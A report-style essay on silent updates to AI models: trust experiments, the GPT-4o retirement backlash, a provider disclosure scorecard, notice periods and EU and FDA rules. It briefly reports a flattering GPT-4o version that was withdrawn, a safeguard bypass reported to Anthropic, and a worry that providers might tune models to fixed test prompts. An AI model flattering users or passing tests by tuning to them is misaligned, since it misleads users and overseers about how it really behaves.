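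After a model changes, users may rely on it too much or give up on it when it is still reliable, and relying too much is probably more common. In Mohanty and colleagues' experiment, people were no better than chance at telling whether a model had changed, so many users would carry on as usual. Users who know about an update often assume it helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports Zhang and colleagues' finding that users often keep trusting a system even when an update makes it worse. People are more likely to give up on a reliable system after reading others' complaints about it.

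In *Not someone, but something*, an opinion paper on medical AI, Beger (2025) claims that trust erodes when a system changes silently. The paper has no data of its own, and the claim can apply only to changes that people discover or suspect. An undetected change leaves their trust as it was. If the change made the system worse, this is more dangerous than a loss of trust, because nobody starts checking the system's answers.

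### Warnings and improvements

A general warning that models change, which providers can say they already give, applies equally every day. It gives users no more reason to check answers today than yesterday, and does not tell them which answers to check. Hatherley notes that developers often fail to revise a model's documentation when they update it, and that even revised documents may be too broad to help with a particular decision.

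Providers can also object, more convincingly, that most updates improve the system. But a more accurate system can still leave its experienced users worse off, as Bansal and colleagues showed with their game. Hatherley likewise argues that the performance of the person and the system together matters more than the system's alone.

The reply also depends on the provider knowing that the update is an improvement. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but the company withdrew it within days of releasing it. Even when an update is better, users would benefit just as much if the provider announced it.

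Hatherley warns that telling people about every change could overload those who already have difficult decisions to make, and users who get a notice every other day may stop reading them. The argument for announcing changes is therefore strongest when the changes affect answers people rely on without checking. It gives a provider little reason to notify everyone of a change that users would never encounter.

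### Experiments on trust after an update

Wang and Yin tested what happens when a system's recommendations stay the same but its reasons change. Participants judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous. For each one, an AI model gave a prediction and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it, such as the texture of the cap.

After 15 mushrooms, the researchers told everyone that the model was updating and made them wait a little to make this believable. They then divided participants between three new models. All three made the same predictions but gave explanations that differed by varying amounts from those of the old model. The researchers measured similarity for each mushroom as:

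similarity = (highlighted features that both models share) ÷ 2

The averages were 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. Wang and Yin measured trust by asking participants to rate it and by counting how often their final answers matched the model's. Neither measure differed reliably between the groups.

Among the 98 participants who had understood the old model, those who perceived a bigger change in the explanations were more likely to think the model had become more accurate. Those who thought it more accurate also trusted it more. But the three models made identical predictions, so a bigger change in the explanations did not indicate a more accurate model. People may assume that a more visible update is a better one.

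A second experiment used loan applications, where most people have some idea of what matters. For some participants, the explanations switched from details such as the month of the loan to more sensible ones such as income and credit score. For others, they switched the opposite way. Participants' reported trust and satisfaction rose or fell with how well the explanations matched common sense, but how often they followed the recommendations did not reliably change. A provider that only surveyed its users could therefore see a loss of trust even though people were relying on the system as much as before.

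Solomon and colleagues studied updates that could make a software agent worse. Their 280 participants watched the agent play a simple game of collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and they corrected its moves. After each of five rounds, the program offered a new agent chosen to match the corrections. In a group that received every update automatically, the new agent had a higher average score over 18 game boards than the old one in 65% of comparisons.

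That group got only a text notice of each update. The other participants watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board they had just used for their corrections, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

The researchers had told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. Even so, when an update was harmful overall, those who saw the familiar board made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board with the biggest difference. Accurate evidence may have misled some people in the familiar-board group, since an agent could improve on the one board they saw and get worse on others. A user who judges an update by retrying a request that went wrong before it could be misled in the same way.

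At the end, participants could earn a bonus by either letting the agent play or playing themselves. In the group that had seen the boards with the biggest differences, participants who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. This pattern is close to what calibrated trust means in practice, and no other group showed it.

This group's final agents also scored 9.77 points on average, compared with 8.11 in the group that got only notices. But the notice-only group could not refuse an update, so the gap combines the effects of better information and the ability to refuse.

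Participants in both studies knew about every update, so neither study shows how they would have reacted to unannounced ones. The closest evidence on the effect of notice comes from a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves. According to Solomon and colleagues, it found that merely telling users a model had been updated could help to repair trust after failures. Beger cites a similar finding that people trusted an AI system more after a mistake if they received a plausible reason for the mistake.

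Both results concern how much people trust a system, and more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. If a provider announces an update after a run of errors but the update fixes nothing, the notice could restore trust that users had been right to withdraw.

To test directly whether a notice that the model has changed helps people rely on the right answers or just makes them more cautious about everything, researchers would need four groups. They would change the model for two groups, keep it the same for the other two, and tell one group in each pair that it had changed. They would then compare how much each group relied on answers that had got worse and on answers that had not.

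### How GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum almost immediately. Some people had lost a model their work depended on, while others felt they had lost a companion. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user called the change a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

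By Sunday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring GPT-4o back and said that ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering. In a post on X, he admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work.

Accounts of how much warning users had seem to conflict. Boles (2026) writes in *Chatbot attachment issues* that OpenAI advertised GPT-5 ahead of time, whereas Platformer says users lost the old models without warning. SBS quotes a Reddit user who "lost my only friend overnight with no warning".

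Both accounts can be true. OpenAI had been promoting GPT-5 for months. But according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, it did not say it would shut down GPT-4o until it announced GPT-5. Users therefore had a day or so of notice at most that they would lose the old model.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and said it would track the model's use before deciding when to retire it. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, giving users at least 13 days' notice. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could still be about 100,000 people.

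OpenAI had taken account of these users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users choose a friendlier style, but many were not satisfied. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before GPT-4o was due to be retired, a host said that thousands of messages about the model were coming in. Some users were trying to build their own versions through OpenAI's developer service, where GPT-4o was still available.

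It may be impossible to train an exact replacement for a model that users are attached to. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that, according to an OpenAI developer, random factors change a model's personality with every training run, so the company could not recreate GPT-4o's character. If so, users could get the same model back only if the company ran the old weights again.

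### What users posted about the loss

Boles reports that De Freitas and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT in the 30 days before and after a major update to each app. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika's 2023 update and from 20% to 33% after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users of both apps said their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

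Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These are counts of words, and De Freitas cautions that they aren't clinical assessments.

In their earlier analysis of the Replika update, the researchers found that the negative share rose by only about 11 percentage points, compared with 25 here. The two analyses covered different posts, and the gap suggests that the measured size of the reaction depends heavily on how researchers select and classify posts.

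Reddit users also choose whether to post, and De Freitas notes that they are more likely than average to be heavy users. A rise in the negative share doesn't even require any regular poster to become unhappier. Suppose a forum normally gets 100 posts a day, 20 of them negative. If an update brings in 20 extra complaints from people who rarely post, the negative share becomes:

(20 + 20) ÷ (100 + 20) ≈ 33%

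This would match the rise on the ChatGPT forum even if the regular posters had not changed what they wrote. The extra complaints would still be real, but they would be weak evidence of how most users felt.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) looked more closely at what protesters were asking for. She collected 1,482 English-language X posts tagged #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025 and sorted them by theme with a second researcher. About 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, about 27% described a relationship with it, and 6% described both.

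Some of the practical complaints were about the lack of notice. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. Others objected that they could no longer choose a model. Some posters also distinguished the assistant from the company. One asked fellow users not to hate GPT-5, saying that OpenAI's greed wasn't the model's fault.

Lai then tested whether posts about lost choice were also more likely to demand rights, such as consent or a say in the decision. She used lists of words to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice, from 0 to 3:

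| Language about lost choice | Posts | Demanded rights | Expressed grief or attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or indirect (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai concludes that taking away users' choice was a key factor in turning private complaints into a collective protest about rights. Her interpretation is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The whole difference comes from 16 of the 31 posts in the last row. The full set of posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific people could have produced much of the pattern. Someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is also already close to talking about rights. Lai treats the difference as suggestive and the results as associations, and she notes that people may exaggerate their grief or anger for a public audience.

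She also found few posts about taking a companion to another service. Many protesters believed their companion could not exist without GPT-4o, and one wrote that without it "he's not Rui". But almost all of Lee and colleagues' interviewees saw the platform as only a channel for their companion. The difference may come from how the researchers found people. Anyone who posts under #Keep4o wants that model back, so someone who has happily moved a companion to Claude has little reason to join in.

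Reactions may also have differed by language. In a sample of 150 posts from several platforms on 8 and 9 August, the Japanese posts were mostly about loss and expressed attachment much more often, while the English posts contained more anger, criticism and memes. With so few posts, the difference could partly reflect who happened to post on each platform, but it is a reason not to treat English-language forums as typical of users everywhere.

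### Whether notice would have made a difference

The reaction on Replika's forum was stronger than the one on ChatGPT's, and OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. This comparison can't show whether the advertising reduced the reaction, because the products also differ. Replika's update removed a romantic feature, while ChatGPT is a general assistant that many people use only for work. Boles attributes the stronger reaction to Replika's focus on intimacy. OpenAI had also given advance notice only of the new model, not of the loss of older ones.

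Comparing more cases helps only a little:

| Change | Warning that users had | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role play, February 2023 | Apparently none | Luka restores it in March for existing users |
| Anthropic ends access to three Claude 3 models, July 2025 | About two months | Some 200 people hold a funeral in San Francisco |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, August 2025 | Months for GPT-5, a day or so at most for the loss of GPT-4o | OpenAI restores GPT-4o within days for paying users |
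| OpenAI sets a final date for GPT-4o, January 2026 | At least 13 days | Users protest and try to build their own versions |

The Claude 3 funeral and the protests of early 2026 show that people can mourn a model even when they know in advance that it will be retired. Notice may still have helped, but nobody knows how strongly the same people would have reacted without it.

The effect of notice is hard to isolate, even in the two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o, which look like the best comparison because the model was the same and only the second came with real notice. Most users had moved on by 2026, and those who remained were probably the most attached. They had also seen OpenAI reverse its decision once, which gave them a reason to protest again.

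The effects of the lack of notice in August 2025 can't be separated from those of the loss of choice either, because OpenAI imposed both at once. With three months' warning, the person with the creative business could have tested other models and rewritten their prompts, but people who thought of GPT-4o as a friend would still have lost it. In De Freitas and colleagues' earlier experiment, even the option to return to the original companion only partly reduced mourning.

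Advance notice could still matter to people attached to a model. One #Keep4o user, who called GPT-4o Hugh, wished they had been able to say goodbye. Notice could also affect trust in the provider, since some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. One user told Altman that the decision felt cruel and was a good way to lose users' trust forever. A few weeks' warning might have prevented some of that anger, even among people who would have grieved anyway.

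## Telling users about changes and letting them keep a version

A provider that wants to warn users about changes has to decide which ones need a warning, both in the model and in the filters, routing and instructions around it.

### What counts as a silent update

A silent update is one without a publicly named version and date, and it can leave the weights unchanged. Suppose a provider installs a stricter safety classifier in front of the same model, and a question about a virus that was answered on Monday is refused on Tuesday. If the provider doesn't announce the change, Abraham and Bucknall would count it as a silent update.

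Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change. It tells developers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently, but not when any such update happened. Anthropic did disclose the date of one classifier change. Its help page on Claude Fable 5 records an update to the biology classifier on 6 August 2026, although the model kept its name.

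A provider can move an alias to a new snapshot without telling developers. DeepSeek recorded the upgrades behind deepseek-chat in its release notes, so developers could find out about them. Google states only a general rule, that its auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. Developers who know the rule can expect the model to change, but they can't tell from it when a change has happened.

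A switch between models in mid-conversation is harder to classify as an update. OpenAI had announced that it would route distressed conversations to a reasoning model. Each later switch applied that rule and was not itself an update, but the user still got a reply from a different model without being told. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users could not turn the switching off or easily see when it happened, and that one complained of "silent overrides".

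Even when the rule for switching models is public, users need a notice each time it applies. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the app visibly switches to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that similar checks on Opus 5 cover memory, files and search results as well as the user's message. Something the user never typed can therefore trigger a switch, and without a notice they would be unlikely to guess why.

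### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions about what a provider lets outsiders find out. They cover version names, changelogs, chatbots, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Most answers earn one point, but some, such as the length of a notice period, can earn more. The maximum total score is 37.

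The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Some of the individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Exposes versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents snapshots that developers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
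| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the evaluated model is the one served | 0 of 9 |

Eight providers keep a changelog, but the changelogs mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing versions behave, and two flag changes that affect safety.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers use identifiers such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't state which of these OpenAI tested. Only Anthropic identifies a snapshot it tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, although some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions. Outsiders also cannot verify that Anthropic's service runs the version it tested.

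Abraham and Bucknall argue that better links are technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files change. A tester can record the code and later check that it is the same. This check would prove less for a model with secret weights, since outsiders can't recompute the code without the files.

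Outside testing could fill part of the gap, but six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could include benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it, although Cohere has the highest percentage score on the Scorecard. Its score is slightly above OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots don't apply to Cohere.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 evidence entries supported the scores, but did not score the providers independently, so another rater might have judged borderline questions differently. Abraham and Bucknall report no replies from the providers, who might have disputed some scores or pointed to documents the search had missed. But Abraham and Bucknall did look for counterexamples whenever all nine providers scored zero on a question, which makes the zero in the last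 row of the table more credible than any single company's total.

The Scorecard measures public disclosure, so a provider's score does not show how often it changes its models or how many of those changes are silent.

### When a change should trigger disclosure

Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own consequence:

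- **Capability.** The provider repeats its full safety evaluation if benchmark scores move beyond a set limit, refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or the model gains a dangerous ability.
- **Drift.** The provider updates its documentation if replies to a large fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount.
- **Component.** The provider logs any change to parts such as the system prompt, classifiers, router, tools or reasoning budget within a fixed time.

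The stricter virus classifier would set off the component trigger immediately, no matter how it affected replies. An alias that moves to a quite different model would probably set off the drift trigger. But a single model switch mid-conversation would not set off any of the triggers, because the routing rule stays the same. The triggers therefore need to be combined with notices in the app.

The drift trigger also depends on how a provider adds up the changes. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 10 of them about distress, and an update changes the replies to those 10 and no others. Only 1% of replies have changed, which is below a 5% limit, even though the change matters greatly to some users. The provider would catch it by scoring each subject separately.

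Abraham and Bucknall leave open where the limits should be. They expect providers to object to the cost, and warn that some might tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders test with secret ones, would make such tuning harder.

### Release notes and notices in the app

Release notes are easy to publish, but they mostly help developers and keen users who look for them. They can meet the definition of disclosure without being much use. For example, the 10 February 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model release notes* says that GPT-5.2 Instant's replies should be "more measured and grounded in tone". The entry gives a version and a date, but a user can't tell from it which conversations will be different.

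According to the 9 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*, a copy of the ChatGPT release notes, Plus and Pro subscribers no longer switch to a smaller voice model when they reach a usage limit. From this entry, subscribers can tell whether they are affected and what will happen.

Developers need still more detail. Chishti and colleagues point out that release notes describe general improvements but not an application's own requirements for formatting or error handling. A provider can't test every customer's software, so developers would need to test their own even if the notes were very good.

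Notices inside the product are easy to display and reach ordinary users when a change affects them, but they take up users' attention. After the complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI let people see which model had written a reply by hovering over the "Regenerate" button, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. This helps only those who know where to look, and they can learn little from a model's name about how its answers differ.

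The evidence for notices is limited. In the experiments described earlier, telling people about an update or the reason for a mistake could restore trust, but the experiments did not show that it helped people rely on the right answers.

Microsoft's guidelines for designing AI products cover telling users about changes and limiting disruption. One of them, *Notify users about changes*, advises designers to announce major model updates so that people can adjust their expectations. It gives the example of a fitness tracker that used to count steps badly on hills and stairs. If the owner doesn't know this has improved, they won't benefit from it. Microsoft also warns that a model that is better overall can be worse at some tasks.

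Microsoft's guideline *Update and adapt cautiously* recommends considering the size and frequency of changes, studying how they could disrupt users, and checking for new errors on tasks the system used to do well. This fits the results of Bansal and colleagues' game. However, Microsoft's guidelines are advice to designers and set no limits or deadlines.

### Keeping a version or comparing two

**Pinned snapshots** mainly help developers, who can keep using the version they tested. The provider has to run an extra model, and the developer misses the new version's improvements. People who use the ordinary apps usually can't pin a version.

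Developers also have to know which names are pinned. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, because the company changed its naming system between the two. Replies can still vary when the weights are pinned. Developers using Anthropic's API could reduce random variation by lowering the temperature until the company removed that setting in October 2026. Chauvin and colleagues monitored OpenAI's endpoints and found no changes, which is some evidence that providers can keep snapshots stable.

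Continued access to a retired model is most valuable to people attached to it and to researchers who want to compare it with newer ones. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how the company formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, unusually, kept it available to all paying users of its app and to developers who ask for it. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved its character, and has not promised to do the same for other models.

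Anthropic made a broader promise in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could then bring back a model exactly, which retraining can't do, but users can't talk to a model while its weights are only in storage. Even access may not fully satisfy them, since the option to go back to the old version only partly reduced mourning in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

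In a **gradual rollout**, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users first, which protects everyone else if it finds a fault in time. But two people with the same app can then have different versions, and their reports of how it behaves will seem to contradict each other unless they can see which version they have.

A small trial can miss rare problems. If a fault harms one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 20,000 conversations has about a 14% chance of containing no case. The provider also has to measure the right thing, which OpenAI failed to do when it tested the flattering GPT-4o update on a small number of users.

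**A period with both versions available** helps anyone who needs to test a replacement. The provider pays to run both, and users spend time comparing them. Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for developers:

1. Write down what the application needs, such as valid formatting in every reply.
2. Group test prompts by the kind of failure that would matter, and run each several times.
3. Compare the results for each group with a limit set in advance.
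4. Hold back the new version for review if any group fails.

Their example is a programming assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. In their small trial of Claude models, database and login functions remained fairly stable while tasks with structured output changed more, a difference that an overall average could have hidden.

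Checking limits like these reliably takes many tests. With 20 prompts run once each, a pass rate above 95% means passing all 20. A model with a true pass rate of 97% would fail this check about 46% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would pass about 12% of the time. Chishti and colleagues chose their limits by intuition and leave calibrating them to later work.

Ordinary users can compare versions too. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises people to try newer models on their most important conversations as soon as the company announces a retirement. It also suggests asking Claude to read conversations they valued and write instructions for itself. But users may not pick tests that reveal how the versions differ. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, people were much better at judging harmful updates when they saw cases where the two versions differed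 most. A provider could likewise show users pairs of replies that illustrate the biggest changes, including those that some users will dislike.

### How much notice users get

OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods for developers. The table shows OpenAI's policies as of mid-November 2026 and those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* as of early December.

| Models | Minimum notice before retirement |
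|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Much shorter, for example 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days |

Both companies also email developers who use a model through the company's own API. OpenAI reserves the right to act faster for safety or compliance reasons. In an August 2026 copy of its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but it had removed that promise by November.

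OpenAI appears not to have followed its six-month rule with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On 14 October 2026, it announced that developers would lose access to these models on 14 January 2027, three months later. OpenAI gives no reason on its page for the shorter period.

Developers may have less time to test a replacement model than the notice period suggests, because the recommended replacement can change. In June 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-5 in December. In August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer who had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol then had to choose between starting again and moving to a model OpenAI no longer recommended.

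Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice for the seven model retirements it announced between December 2025 and November 2026, which is close to its minimum notice period. It gave about six months for Opus 3. But it also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5, so developers can plan further ahead.

These dates don't apply everywhere, because Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they operate. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Claude 3 Haiku ended on Anthropic's service in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days.

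The help pages for ordinary app users don't state a minimum notice period. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement of GPT-4o, but ChatGPT users got 15 days. Developers using the chatgpt-4o-latest version had three months. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April, seven weeks longer than everyone else.

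It makes sense to give companies time to rewrite their software, but the people most likely to be attached to a model use it through the app, and they got the shortest notice. OpenAI automatically moved their conversations to newer models, which kept the history but not necessarily the old model's way of responding.

### What a useful notice would say

A useful notice identifies the situations in which the assistant will behave differently, since users can't recheck everything. It gives the version and date, and lists what got worse, what improved, and what users can do. It also distinguishes changes in what the assistant detects from changes in how it responds.

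OpenAI's update on distress in October 2025 had some of these elements. OpenAI gave the date it took effect, 3 October, and reported the fall in unsatisfactory replies. A user would also want to know how often the new model mistakes ordinary messages for distress. A short notice for an assistant with such a change might read as follows, with invented figures:

> From 3 March, version 4.2 is more likely to treat messages about poor sleep, hopelessness or not coping as signs of distress. As in version 4.1, it will reply to signs of distress more gently and sometimes suggest people to contact. In our tests, it missed 6 in 100 messages that clinicians judged to show distress, down from 15. It also mistook 4 in 100 ordinary messages for distress, up from 2, mostly because of dark jokes and fiction. We retrained the model, but your memory and settings have not changed. If it misreads you, you can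 tell it. Adults can switch back to version 4.1 in Settings until 3 June, but that version misses more signs of distress.

The second paragraph matters because most people who see a change will see a mistake. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 messages show distress. The new version recognises 9 more of these than the old one, but it also misreads 198 more of the other 9,900. A notice that mentioned only the improvement would leave most of the affected users puzzled.

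The provider would do better to show this notice before a conversation starts than during it, when a person in distress has more urgent things to read.

### The case against full notice and permanent access

Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger covers even changes with no noticeable effect, so it could add to the overload of notices that Hatherley warns about. But a provider could log every change publicly without notifying every user. It could describe noticeable changes in release notes and reserve notices in the app for changes to answers that people rely on without checking. A notice about a switch could appear only when the switch affects someone's request, so that it doesn't bother other users.

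The provider still has to judge which changes matter, but if it wrongly thinks one is trivial, outsiders could at least find that change in the log.

A provider may need to fix a security weakness within hours, and publishing the details could help attackers. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how Anthropic responded to a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, announced the fix, and told users they would be notified if the classifier blocked their request. This suggests a workable compromise, in which the provider acts first, publishes the date and general purpose of the change soon afterwards, and withholds the technical details for as long as they are dangerous.

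When a safeguard blocks requests visibly, attackers learn that an attempt has failed and can try another. A hidden safeguard makes this harder, but it also gives honest users worse answers without explanation. According to a second-hand report by Tech Jack Solutions, Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a classifier that secretly weakened some replies, and Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback within days. Anthropic reportedly kept the same threshold for flagging requests.

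Some old models are too unsafe to keep available. For example, nobody has a good claim to permanent access to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Adding new filters to an old model can reduce the danger, but it may then no longer feel like the same assistant to users. For a dangerous model, supervised access for researchers is a better compromise than general access.

A provider that withdraws a model for safety reasons should say so, because users can't otherwise tell whether it did so for safety or to save money. We can't learn much about safety withdrawals from Opus 3, because Anthropic considered it its most aligned model at release.

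**Serving costs.** Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* doubted this, reasoning that most of the cost comes from computing replies for millions of users, so a rarely used model should be cheap to keep available. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI offers developers around 100 models.

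Both sides may be partly right. Computing a reply costs money whichever model is used, but each extra model also needs memory, maintenance and machines ready to run it. If these fixed costs came to $1 million a year, they would be $10 per user for a model with 100,000 users and $2,000 per user for a model with 500. Neither company publishes the real figures.

Cost is a good argument against keeping every model instantly available, but a weaker one for removing access entirely. A provider could charge more for an old model, serve it more slowly or run it only at certain times. Anthropic already limits Opus 3 to paying users and developers who apply, and OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

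### What the law requires

The most relevant consumer rule is Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770, which covers digital services that people receive over time. The directive can apply to free services if the consumer provides personal data that the company uses for more than running the service. A company can make changes needed to keep the service in line with the contract and the law, such as security updates, without meeting Article 19's conditions. It can make other changes only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company clearly tells the consumer about the change.

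If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must explain the change and its timing reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. The consumer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the contract's requirements.

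Article 19 therefore gives companies a legal reason to offer the old version, although it doesn't require them to. Its application to changes in an AI's character is less clear. If an assistant can no longer read documents, the subscriber has plainly lost some use of the service. Someone whose AI companion has become cold could argue the same, but a court might treat the change as minor or as a matter of taste.

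The EU AI Act mainly covers safety and compliance. Article 43 requires a new assessment when a high-risk system, such as some used in hiring or medicine, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count. Under Article 25, another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become responsible as its provider.

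Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation up to date and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks and to reduce those risks. None of these articles gives ordinary users a right to be told about each retraining. Abraham and Bucknall note that the European Commission's guidance on modified models offers a threshold based on computing power, but that this mainly concerns fine-tuning and misses many changes to routers, filters and prompts.

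The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for medical devices that use AI. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

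The guidance also recommends that manufacturers explain how they will tell users about updates, and the law lets the FDA require labelling that keeps the device safe as it changes. A hospital could therefore know in advance which parts of a diagnostic system may change and what tests each new version must pass. The scheme suits products with a narrow purpose, because the manufacturer can list the likely changes and test them against known answers. A chatbot sold for everyday conversation usually falls outside it, even if many people ask it about their health.
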